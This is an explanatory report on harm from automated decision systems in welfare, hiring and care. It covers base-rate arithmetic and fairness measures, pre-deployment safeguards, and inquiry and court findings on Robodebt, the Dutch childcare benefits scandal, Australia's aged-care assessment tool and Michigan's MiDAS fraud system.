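# Harm from automated decisions in everyday life, and the case for safeguards before deployment

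## How software decides about people, and how it goes wrong

An automated decision system is software whose output makes, or materially shapes, a decision about a person. Employers use these systems to sort job applications, lenders to grant or refuse credit, landlords to screen tenants, insurers and hospitals to allocate care, and public agencies to decide who receives a benefit and whom to investigate for fraud. A British medical school was already sorting its applicants by computer in the 1980s, decades before the current wave of AI. Usually a developer builds the system and a separate deployer (the employer, lender, insurer or agency) uses it on people.

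Rules on automated decisions can apply even when a human makes the final decision. California's employment regulations cover any computational process that makes a decision or helps a human make one, according to DLA Piper's *California AI employment regulations take effect* (2025). Canada's rules for federal departments are similar. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts a decision as partly automated even when the software only gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation.

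In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) noted that people often rubber-stamp what a computer proposes, because they lack the time or skill to do more or because following the computer shifts responsibility away from them. This deference, usually called automation bias, weakens the human override, which is a person's power to replace the system's output with a different decision. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2025) described a commercial version of the problem, in which vendors sell a tool by promising full automation and then, when errors come to light, point to fine print that requires a human to always make the final decision.

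### From data to consequence

Many of these systems calculate a risk score from data about a person. The deployer compares the score with a threshold and takes some action affecting the person if the score falls on one side of it.

When someone applies for a loan, the bank's software uses her income, debts and record of missed payments to estimate the chance that she will default. If the estimate is 6% and the bank's threshold is 8%, she gets the loan. If the estimate were 9%, the bank would refuse her or charge a higher interest rate.

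In hiring, the threshold is often a rank. An employer with 1,000 applications and time for 50 interviews runs the résumés through a screening tool and invites the 50 applicants with the highest scores. The applicant ranked 51st may be able to do the job, but whether she gets an interview depends on who else applied.

A benefits agency might compare a claimant's declaration with tax records and estimate the probability of fraud. If the probability is above a set threshold, the case goes to an investigator. In a harsher design, the payment stops at once and the claimant has to prove she was entitled to it.

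No amount of data can settle where to set the threshold, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Narayanan complains that most research comparing algorithms with human judges avoids this question, but cites an exception from criminal justice. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending different lengths of time in jail. The respondents rated even short stays in jail as a grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that a defendant would have to pose an extremely high risk of serious crime to justify detention before trial, and that no existing tool can identify such people. Their method is open to dispute, but it weighs the harm of both kinds of mistake, which few deployers do.

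### Rules, trained models and language models

Three kinds of software make or inform decisions about people. In a fixed-rule system, people write every step, such as "if declared income exceeds a limit, reduce the payment." For a trained predictive model, developers supply past cases labeled with their outcomes (repaid or defaulted, honest or fraudulent). A statistical procedure finds which characteristics went along with which outcome, and the model uses those patterns to score new cases. A language model, the technology behind chatbots, is trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. A deployer can ask it to rate a résumé or summarize a claimant's file for a caseworker. Because it needs no labeled cases from the deployer, it is quick to adopt and easy to adopt without testing. *Potential Harms and Mitigation Practices for Automated Decision-making and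 Generative AI* (Ezzell, 2025) lists invented facts, misunderstandings and inconsistency among the characteristic faults of language models in sensitive settings.

The law sometimes treats the three differently. The EU's AI Act leaves out software that only executes rules written entirely by people. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) also place some uses of long-established statistical methods, including linear and logistic regression, outside the Act. Canada's directive covers everything from rules and regression to generative AI if the software replaces or assists human judgment. It leaves out software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18.

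The wider definition is more useful for studying harm. Losing a month's rent does a claimant the same harm whether the cause was simple arithmetic or a neural network, and some of the most notorious cases, including Australia's Robodebt welfare-debt scheme, involved no machine learning.

### Why most flagged people can be innocent

A system that sorts people can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a person wrongly flagged, such as an honest claimant marked as a fraudster, and a false negative is a person wrongly missed. Changing the threshold for flagging people reduces one kind of error but increases the other. For example, a higher threshold for fraud flags fewer honest people but misses more fraudsters.

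The proportion of flagged people who are guilty depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of the population that has the property the system looks for. Suppose an agency pays 100,000 claimants, 1% of whom are committing fraud. Its detector flags 90% of the fraudulent claimants and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
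| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,850 people flagged, 900 are guilty. That is about 15%. The detector is nonetheless right about 95% of all claimants, and a vendor could truthfully advertise the figure. (A program that flagged nobody would be right about 99%.)

The general formula is short. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of fraud the detector catches and *f* the share of honest people it wrongly flags. Then the guilty share of those flagged is

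*p* = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

This gives 0.009 / 0.0585, or 15%, when *b* is 1%, and two thirds when *b* is 10% with the same detector. The developer would have to cut *f* from 5% to about 0.9% to make even half the flags correct at the 1% base rate.

The same formula underlies a long argument about fairness. A bias audit measures how a system's outputs differ between groups of people. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica did this for COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants for the risk of reoffending. It found that among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had flagged Black people at nearly twice the rate of White people. COMPAS does satisfy another standard, calibration, which means that a given score corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in every group. As Narayanan notes, the two standards may be incompatible. If *p* and *s* are equal for two groups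 whose base rates differ, *f* must differ too. An audit can report both measures, but someone still has to decide which one matters for a particular decision.

### How systems fail

Automated decisions mainly go wrong when the rule is wrong, the software relies on the wrong proxy, the data are unrepresentative, the system is used outside the setting it was tested in, or people have no working way to appeal. Several of these failures often occur together.

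A rule can be wrong because programmers misread the law, or because they faithfully coded a bad policy. A misreading in code affects everyone the software decides about, whereas a clerk's misreading affects only that clerk's cases. Even a lawful rule may fit the facts poorly, a weakness that Zuiderveen Borgesius traces to the "expert systems" of the 1980s, whose hand-written logic needed sharp categories even for things that vary by degree.

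A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Nobody can measure "a good employee" directly, so a company might use punctuality. In Zuiderveen Borgesius's example, poorer people tend to live further from work and so arrive late more often. If immigrants are poorer on average, a model trained to find punctual staff will mark them down, including those who outperform their colleagues at everything else. The model would still be predicting what the company asked it to predict. A widely studied American health-care score went wrong in a similar way because it used past medical spending as a proxy for illness.

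Data can be unrepresentative because past decisions were prejudiced or because the data were collected unevenly. The British medical school built its program from the admission files of earlier years, and the program discriminated against women and applicants of immigrant background, just as the earlier selectors had. Police records can be uneven because officers who patrol one neighborhood more heavily will record more crime there, whatever the true rate. A model trained on those records will send officers back to the same neighborhood. A fraud detector would have the same defect if it were trained on the records of an agency that had mostly investigated one kind of claimant.

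A tool that works in the setting where it was tested can fail in another, even if its code hasn't changed. Suppose the detector above was tested on cases that caseworkers already found suspicious, 10% of which were fraudulent, and two in three of its flags were correct. If the agency then runs it on all claimants, among whom the fraud rate is only 1%, about six in seven flags will be false. Under Canada's guide, a department that applies an existing system to a different population, or lends it to another department, must treat it as a new system and update its assessment.

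Some products have not been properly tested in any setting. Narayanan writes that, as far as he knows, vendors of hiring tools have never allowed independent audits of whether the scores predict job performance. Journalists who tested one video-interview product got much higher scores for the same recording after digitally adding a bookshelf behind the candidate.

Finally, people may have nobody to complain to. Narayanan finds this especially common where agencies have used software to accuse people of welfare fraud, often on flawed data. He thinks this problem is harder to correct than a statistical disparity because appeals need staff, and agencies automated in large part to save on staff.

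Ahmad, Stigholt and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems' negative social impact and factors*, reviewed 28 systems with reported or potential ill effects and found much the same causes: unrepresentative data, proxies, existing prejudice and inappropriate use. But they did not search exhaustively, and where a source gave no cause, they inferred one from similar technology. Their review is therefore better evidence for the kinds of failure than for how often each occurs, which is harder to establish.

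### Errors and harms

An error is a wrong output, while a harm is what happens to a person, such as having money taken or care cut, losing a job, or spending months in distress. Ezzell, writing for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, sorts harms into lost opportunity, economic loss, social detriment (which includes emotional distress), and loss of liberty or life.

The harm to the 4,950 honest claimants depends on what happens after a flag, so the number of errors alone doesn't measure it. If an investigator looks at the file and closes it the same afternoon, the agency has wasted some working hours and few claimants will ever know. But if a flag stops the payment, the same error rate leaves thousands of households without income.

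Software can also cause harm without making an error. Ezzell gives the example of higher car insurance prices for people who work night shifts, which may be actuarially correct and are typically legal, but strike many people as unfair. Narayanan argues that automated personality tests demean applicants whether or not the scores are biased, and that employers impose them mostly on retail and call-center workers, and rarely on the engineers and psychologists who build them. Ezzell also cautions that people make bad decisions too, and that a harm from software may or may not be worse than what a human process would have caused.

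### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

In legal terms, a rule or tool has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended the harm. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) outlines the three steps of the traditional American test. First, the worker shows that a specific practice causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer then answers that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. The worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

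The four-fifths rule is a rough screen for disparities in hiring. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies adopted in 1978, and it compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio is 42/60, or 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule does not test whether a tool picks good applicants. A lottery would tend to pass it, given enough applicants, and Narayanan has called some hiring products "elaborate random number generators". In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) frames the civil-rights question as whether the screen measures what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces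 the law on job discrimination.

The federal guidelines may not last. Knappenberger reported that in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared them unconstitutional because they allow liability based on effects alone. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. States can set their own rules, and California's forbid AI hiring tools that have a disparate impact even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate, according to the National Law Review.

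### Safeguards before deployment

Lawsuits, fines and compensation act ex post, after the harm. Testing and approval act ex ante, before it, and economists have long compared the two. A pre-deployment safeguard is a check or protection that must be in place before a deployer uses a system on people at scale. There are seven main ones:

- An impact assessment is a written examination, before use, of whom a system may hurt, how, and what the deployer will do about it. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that officials complete, approve and publish theirs before a system goes into production.
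- Validation on local data means running the system on the deployer's own past cases, with known outcomes, to see whether the scores predict anything there.
- In a shadow run the system produces outputs on real cases but nobody acts on them.
- A limited pilot lets the outputs count, for a small number of people. Canada's directive applies in full to pilots, because the clients in them are real.
- An outside audit puts the system in front of examiners who neither built it nor bought it. They may test for bias, for validity or for both. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a review by qualified experts, with at least a plain-language summary published before production.
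- Approval by an authority gives a regulator, or an official outside the project, the power to refuse.
- An appeal route built before launch tells people that software played a part in the decision, gives them reasons, and takes them to someone with the power of human override.

If investigators checked 200 of the fraud detector's 5,850 flagged files at random during a shadow run, they would find fraud in about 31. The agency would then know that most of its flags were false before it sent any letters. Finding the missed fraud this way would take a far larger sample, because only about one in 940 unflagged claimants is guilty.

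The agency could also estimate in advance how much capacity it needs to handle appeals. If all 4,950 innocent people appealed and one officer could settle ten appeals a week, that officer would need nine and a half years to clear the queue.

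## What public inquiries found about benefit systems

Public inquiries have produced some of the fullest accounts of automated decisions going wrong, because they can obtain internal emails and question the officials who wrote them. Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal are especially well documented. The Australian government used simple arithmetic and the Dutch tax authority relied partly on a trained model, but both demanded large sums from people who owed little or nothing. Australia's newer aged-care assessment tool, which drew two critical reports in late 2026, is still in use.

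### How Robodebt created debts

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme called Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments. A royal commission, which the BBC's *Robodebt* describes as the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, investigated the scheme for 11 months and reported in July 2023. The blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces the commission's overview of how the scheme worked.

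Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight, so someone who works for part of the year is entitled to help in the fortnights without pay. But employers reported total pay to the tax office for longer periods, often the whole financial year. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, compared those totals with what recipients had declared. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, the software divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned in each one.

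Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half, truthfully declaring no income. Her employer reports A$26,000. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly earnings above A$150.

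| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | A$175 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,525. With the 10% penalty that DHS could add, she would face a demand for almost A$6,100, even though she owes nothing.

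Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It can also understate real debts. If a recipient stayed on this benefit all year and hid A$4,000 that she earned in two fortnights, she would owe both of those payments, a total of A$1,200, but averaging would put her debt at A$50. Before the scheme began, DHS had evidence of how badly the method performed. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), DHS's own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff had worked out by hand.

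### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

DHS had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt. Each year it selected about 20,000 files in which an overpayment looked most likely. A compliance officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Officers seldom used averaging, and usually only with the recipient's agreement. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. The planners assumed that so many discrepancies meant recipients owed a great deal of money. The Commission pointed out that a discrepancy is not necessarily an overpayment, and that the earlier reviews had probably already recovered most of what people owed for those years.

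The new process also moved the burden of proof to recipients, who had to account for earnings from as long as five years before, although the DHS website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. DHS staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. Letters went to old addresses, and when nobody answered, the software averaged the income and raised a debt. Answering could be just as harmful, because many people logged on and confirmed the annual figure, which was correct, without any warning that DHS would then spread it over fortnights they had not worked.

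In May and June 2015, DHS piloted a manual version of the process on 1,000 recipients and then on another 1,600. About 60% did not respond, far more than the budget forecasts had assumed. Averaging was the default for people who did not reply, so the result implied that most of those contacted could end up with an averaged debt. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, but it was never sent to her. The Commission could not establish whether she heard the results orally or whether her staff were afraid to deliver bad news.

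The online system went live in July 2016 with a limited release, the last stage of which covered about 1,000 recipients. In September DHS began sending 20,000 letters a week, without having properly evaluated the pilot or tested the screens on users. The system sometimes deleted income people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. By January 27, 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

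### Who knew, and why it continued

The Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy and law, objected before the scheme began. In late 2014 its lawyers advised that a debt based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and its policy staff gave a similar warning. Another official advised strongly against the plan in January 2015. The DHS staff who proposed the plan were not lawyers, and the Commission found that they had completely misunderstood the section of the Social Security Act they relied on, which permits a form of averaging only in specific circumstances.

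On February 20, 2015, Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed a brief stating that the plan would need a change in the law. Eleven days later, DHS had a draft Cabinet proposal that said no legislation was necessary. The version that went to ministers in March did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The Commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, knew the document was misleading and kept silent because Morrison wanted the measure and the savings depended on averaging. It faulted Morrison for not asking why the advice about legislation had changed.

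By early 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the Commission considered that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point. Ministers defended it instead. DHS disclosed that about 80% of its first letters in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics described the rest as a 20% error rate. That figure understated the errors, because many of the debts in the 80% were based on averaging.

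Australia had institutions that could have stopped Robodebt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme and asked for the legal advice. DSS at first withheld the 2014 warning, then supplied it with newer, favorable advice and a false account of how DHS had fixed the problem. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited that report against critics for the next two years. DHS also hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to review the scheme. The Commission found that Campbell decided the firm should not deliver its nearly finished report, which detailed the scheme's deficiencies.

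Appeals did not stop the practice either, though some people won them. A tribunal set aside several debts based on averaging, and in March 2017 one of its members ruled that averaging did not provide enough evidence to establish a debt. DHS did not appeal. It corrected the individual cases but kept using averaging, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions. Appeals protect only the people who use them unless someone has a duty to act on the pattern of results. Few recipients could work out from their letters how DHS had calculated the debt.

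In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful. The department paid the invoice but never had the opinion finalized. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the Department of Human Services recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, advised that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. On November 19 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on that basis. It then accepted a court declaration to the same effect in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato.

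The Commission traced much of this to pressure for savings. Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop", the budget already included the savings, and officials learned that their superiors did not want to hear about legal problems. The evidence also showed that welfare fraud was minuscule, despite what ministers had said over the years. DHS eventually added a manual step before averaging, but the debts were still unlawful because staff had to work within the same unlawful rule. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw that the process lacked the information needed to calculate debts. She took her concerns to her supervisors and then to Campbell, but nobody dealt with them.

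### What Robodebt cost

The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, it saved A$406 million and spent A$971 million running, suspending and unwinding the scheme, a net loss of A$565 million. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.75 billion in debts. Some of those people had been overpaid, but nobody knows how many, because DHS never established what most of them owed.

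People wrongly issued debts could lose savings and spend months disputing them. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, told reporters that the agency took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She could not then afford medical care for her daughter. DHS could deduct debts from current benefits, seize tax refunds and send in debt collectors. From mid-2018, it could also bar people with Robodebt debts from leaving the country.

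The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men, Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick, who died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme, and it knew of a third death that appeared to have followed a Robodebt letter. It was confident there had been others, but the agency had no figures, and the Commission accepted that reliable ones would be hard to gather. The evidence about how officials responded is firmer. DHS had known since September 2015 that Cauzzo suffered from anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts, yet his file lacked the marker that should have identified him as vulnerable. The internal investigation after his death missed this omission. Alan Tudge, the minister responsible for DHS, knew by July 2017 of two families who saw the scheme as a factor in a suicide, but he did not order a full review. Tudge denied having been indifferent. Osborne reported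 in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* that Tudge said the agency investigated every suicide linked to it as standard practice.

Compensation has taken much longer than the scheme lasted. An initial class action led to payments of about A$112 million in 2022. After lawyers for the recipients appealed that settlement, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, which the Federal Court approved on June 23, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. With legal and administrative costs, the new settlement could total as much as A$548.5 million. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, The New Daily (2026) reported, which is an average of A$3,800 each. The same outlet put the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, evidently a broader count than the Commission's. The lawyers expect to make fixed payments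 between October 2026 and March 2027. People who ask for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

Without a change in the law, the compensation could have reduced some recipients' benefits. Parliament passed the Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill in September 2026, a week after its introduction, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* described the government's plan to exclude the payments from income tests and from its own debt recovery. Exempting the payments from income tax needs further legislation, which ministers promised by the end of June 2027 in the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

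The Commission put its referrals in a sealed chapter, which the government released nearly two and a half years later, after the resulting investigations had ended, as Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) recounts. The Commission had referred Morrison and five senior officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. That body found serious corrupt conduct by two of the officials: Mark Withnell, for intentionally misleading DSS while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson, for misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, and blamed the departments for Morrison's failure to see that their advice was misleading. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

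### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch tax authority used a model that could discriminate between nationalities. The authority pays parents an allowance toward childcare costs in advance and settles the amount afterward. For the poorest families, the allowance covered more than 90% of the bill, so a demand to repay a full year's allowance could reach tens of thousands of euros.

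From 2013 the authority used a risk classification model to choose which applications to check, as Amnesty International described in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Developers trained the model on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a risk score. An official manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications but received no explanation of the scores. One indicator was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. Amnesty argued that the design treated foreign nationality as a sign of likely fraud and that the model could reinforce this pattern by learning from its own results.

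The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority needed to know whether an applicant was living in the country legally, but it could have established this with less intrusive data. It had also used nationality to search for organized fraud and kept dual nationality records on about 1.4 million people after it no longer needed them. The regulator fined it €2.75 million in December 2021.

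The model affected which parents came under scrutiny, but what happened to them next depended mostly on a recovery rule known as "all or nothing". Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the allowance covers €10,000, and a parent can prove that she paid only €1,800 of her €2,000 share. A proportionate rule might reclaim about €167, the part of the allowance that corresponds to the missing €200. Under the authority's reading of the law, she had to repay the full €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld that reading for years before abandoning it in October 2019. Officials also labeled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary payment plan.

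The authority also found many of its targets without the model. Its fraud team investigated childminding agencies and, in the case that first brought the scandal to public attention, stopped payments to about 300 parents because they used the same agency. If the authority had picked files at random, the same rule would still have ruined families, though it would not have singled out foreigners. The discrimination and the size of the debts therefore had partly separate causes, and removing nationality from the model would have addressed only part of the discrimination.

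In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), a Dutch parliamentary committee held ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the administrative courts responsible for violating basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law", 2024), examined anti-fraud policy more widely and warned that such a scandal could happen again.

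One of the gravest accusations was that the debts had caused the state to take children from their parents. Statistics Netherlands counted 1,115 children of affected parents who had been in out-of-home placements at some time between 2015 and 2020. This count doesn't establish that the scandal was the cause, because poor and single-parent families come into contact with child protection services more often anyway. In 2022 the agency compared affected families with similar unaffected families and found no clear sign that being a victim had raised the chance of a child protection measure. This is evidence against a large average effect, but a comparison of averages can't rule out that debt was the deciding factor in particular families.

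The Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognized as a victim. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied, and it had recognized more than 40,000 of them. Many were still waiting for a decision on further losses.

### Australia's aged-care tool

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) wanted future systems to be open to inspection before they could do similar damage. Among its 57 recommendations, it asked the government to consider a common legal framework for automated decisions. Agencies would explain their systems in plain language, offer a clear path to review, and make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems.

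Australia has used the Integrated Assessment Tool for its Support at Home program, which pays for help such as nursing and cleaning, since November 2025, according to Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*. An assessor visits an older person and enters answers to a long set of questions, and fixed rules turn the answers into a funding level. A separate algorithm rates how urgent the person's case is. Assessors cannot change the result, even if they think it is clinically wrong. The government removed their power to do so against expert advice, according to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*.

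That article also questions the scoring. The tool combines 11 instruments, each validated on its own but with some rate of error. If each were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 11 would be right for only about 57% of people. This figure somewhat overstates the risk, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out and many small errors would not change anyone's funding level. But according to the article, no study has shown how well the combined assessments predict the services people go on to need. The article also suggests that the algorithm may systematically award less than experts would, but confirming this would require comparing the two.

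In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation into Australia's automated aged care assessments, which the country's human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). In findings released on October 26, the Ombudsman concluded that the health department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with the two Robodebt recommendations on automated decisions (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). The department had published information about the funding algorithm on October 6, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could reproduce the algorithm's results.

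The department and the Ombudsman disagreed about whether anyone had properly tested the tool. The department cited 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Trying out questions mainly shows whether assessors can use them and older people can answer them. A shadow run of the final rules, with assessors independently recording the support they would have recommended, would have tested the funding decisions.

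The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing officials to substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. It has defended standardized scoring as a consistent and fair way to divide limited funds, which is an advantage if human assessors would otherwise give similar people very different amounts. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

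In November a Senate committee went further and called for immediate legislation to restore the human override. In its interim report, the committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). The scale of the harm is still unknown. The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong result.

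### What an inquiry can establish

Inquiries are best at establishing what officials knew and when. Robodebt's victims could see that their debts were wrong, but they could not have known about the 2014 legal advice or the removal of averaging from the Cabinet proposal. A statistician could not have found either in payment data. Litigation might have exposed them, but the government worked to avoid a ruling. Inquiries can also separate causes that look like a single failure from outside, as the Dutch investigations did with the risk model, the recovery rule and the conduct of the courts.

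An inquiry's findings depend heavily on its powers and on the honesty of the people it questions. The Ombudsman in 2017 and the royal commission reached opposite conclusions about the same scheme, largely because DSS misled the Ombudsman. Findings about individuals are also less certain than findings about the system. The royal commission and the anti-corruption body applied different legal tests and judged several of the same people differently.

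Inquiries cannot show how typical a case is, because governments usually order them after a scandal. The systems they examine are therefore among the worst, or at least the worst that anyone has noticed. Robodebt and the Dutch scandal show that an unlawful or ruinous rule can affect hundreds of thousands of people and stay in use despite years of complaints, but they don't show what share of benefit systems have such rules.

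## What court and enforcement records show

People who believe an automated system has harmed them can sue without waiting for a government inquiry, and they can sue private companies, which inquiries seldom examine. Regulators can bring cases too. Court records therefore cover employers, landlords, insurers and shops as well as public agencies. However, a complaint contains only one side's allegations. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case early, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would break the law. If the case survives, it moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Most of the cases below settled before trial or have not reached one, so courts have tested few of the central claims.

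### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced its old computers with a $47 million system called MiDAS and laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. Between October 2013 and August 2015 the agency accused more than 40,000 people of fraud. In *Code and Consequences*, the law professor Gilman (2026) describes how the process worked.

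MiDAS searched six years of records for discrepancies. One method spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt did with annual pay, so a truthful report of a week without earnings could look like a lie.

The system then posted a questionnaire to the person's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Many of these people had stopped claiming benefits long before and had no reason to log in, and the agency did not write, email or call to tell them to. If someone failed to answer, or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud without distinguishing deliberate lies from honest mistakes. Benefits stopped at once, and the agency could add a 400% penalty, or $10,000 on a supposed overpayment of $2,500. It collected by seizing tax refunds and garnishing wages. Most people learned of the finding only after the 30 days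 for an appeal had passed, and the agency left more than 90% of calls to its help line unanswered. Gilman takes much of this account from a federal appeals court, which was summarizing the plaintiffs' allegations at a stage when it had to treat them as true.

The evidence on errors is firmer, because it comes from the state. A review of more than 22,000 of the fraud findings concluded that 93% were wrong. (Accounts differ on whether the agency or the state's Auditor General did the review.) The agency later reviewed the rest. Robert Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by software alone were false, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which a person had played some part. The error rate was far lower when people were involved, though staff may have handled different kinds of cases, and 44% is still a very bad rate of false accusations. These percentages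 are shares of the people accused, like the 85% of flagged people who were innocent in the earlier example of an imaginary fraud detector. They don't measure how often MiDAS was right about everyone else.

Grant Bauserman was one of the people accused. In December 2014 the agency told him he owed $19,910 for benefits he had collected over about six months. He appealed on time through the agency's website. The agency passed his appeal to the state's hearing system, which sent it back, and in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund. He sued that September. Three weeks later the agency decided that he had been eligible and had concealed nothing, and it eventually returned his money. Another plaintiff, Teddy Broe, faced a bill of more than $8,000 after the agency sent its notices to an online account he no longer used.

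The courts then took almost seven years to decide whether these men could sue for damages. The agency argued that they had filed too late and that state employment law already gave them other remedies. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people can claim damages from the state for a violation of their constitutional right to due process if no other adequate remedy exists. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have kept an older test that sometimes allows damages, but would have denied them in this case. The majority said that the plaintiffs still had to prove their allegations, which they never did because the state settled for $20 million in 2024.

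Michigan stopped the automatic fraud findings in 2015, under pressure from a federal lawsuit, the press and the federal government. In 2017 it refunded $20.8 million, and the legislature required human involvement in fraud decisions. The state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people. In a separate federal suit by four claimants, two private contractors settled for a total of $180,000, and the courts dismissed the claims against state officials.

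The wider harm is hard to count. Gilman gives the number of accused people who declared bankruptcy as more than 1,000 in one passage and more than 11,000 in another. Some might have gone bankrupt anyway, since they had recently been unemployed, but a demand for tens of thousands of dollars, enforced by garnishing wages, would plausibly bankrupt many people.

### Arkansas's home-care formula

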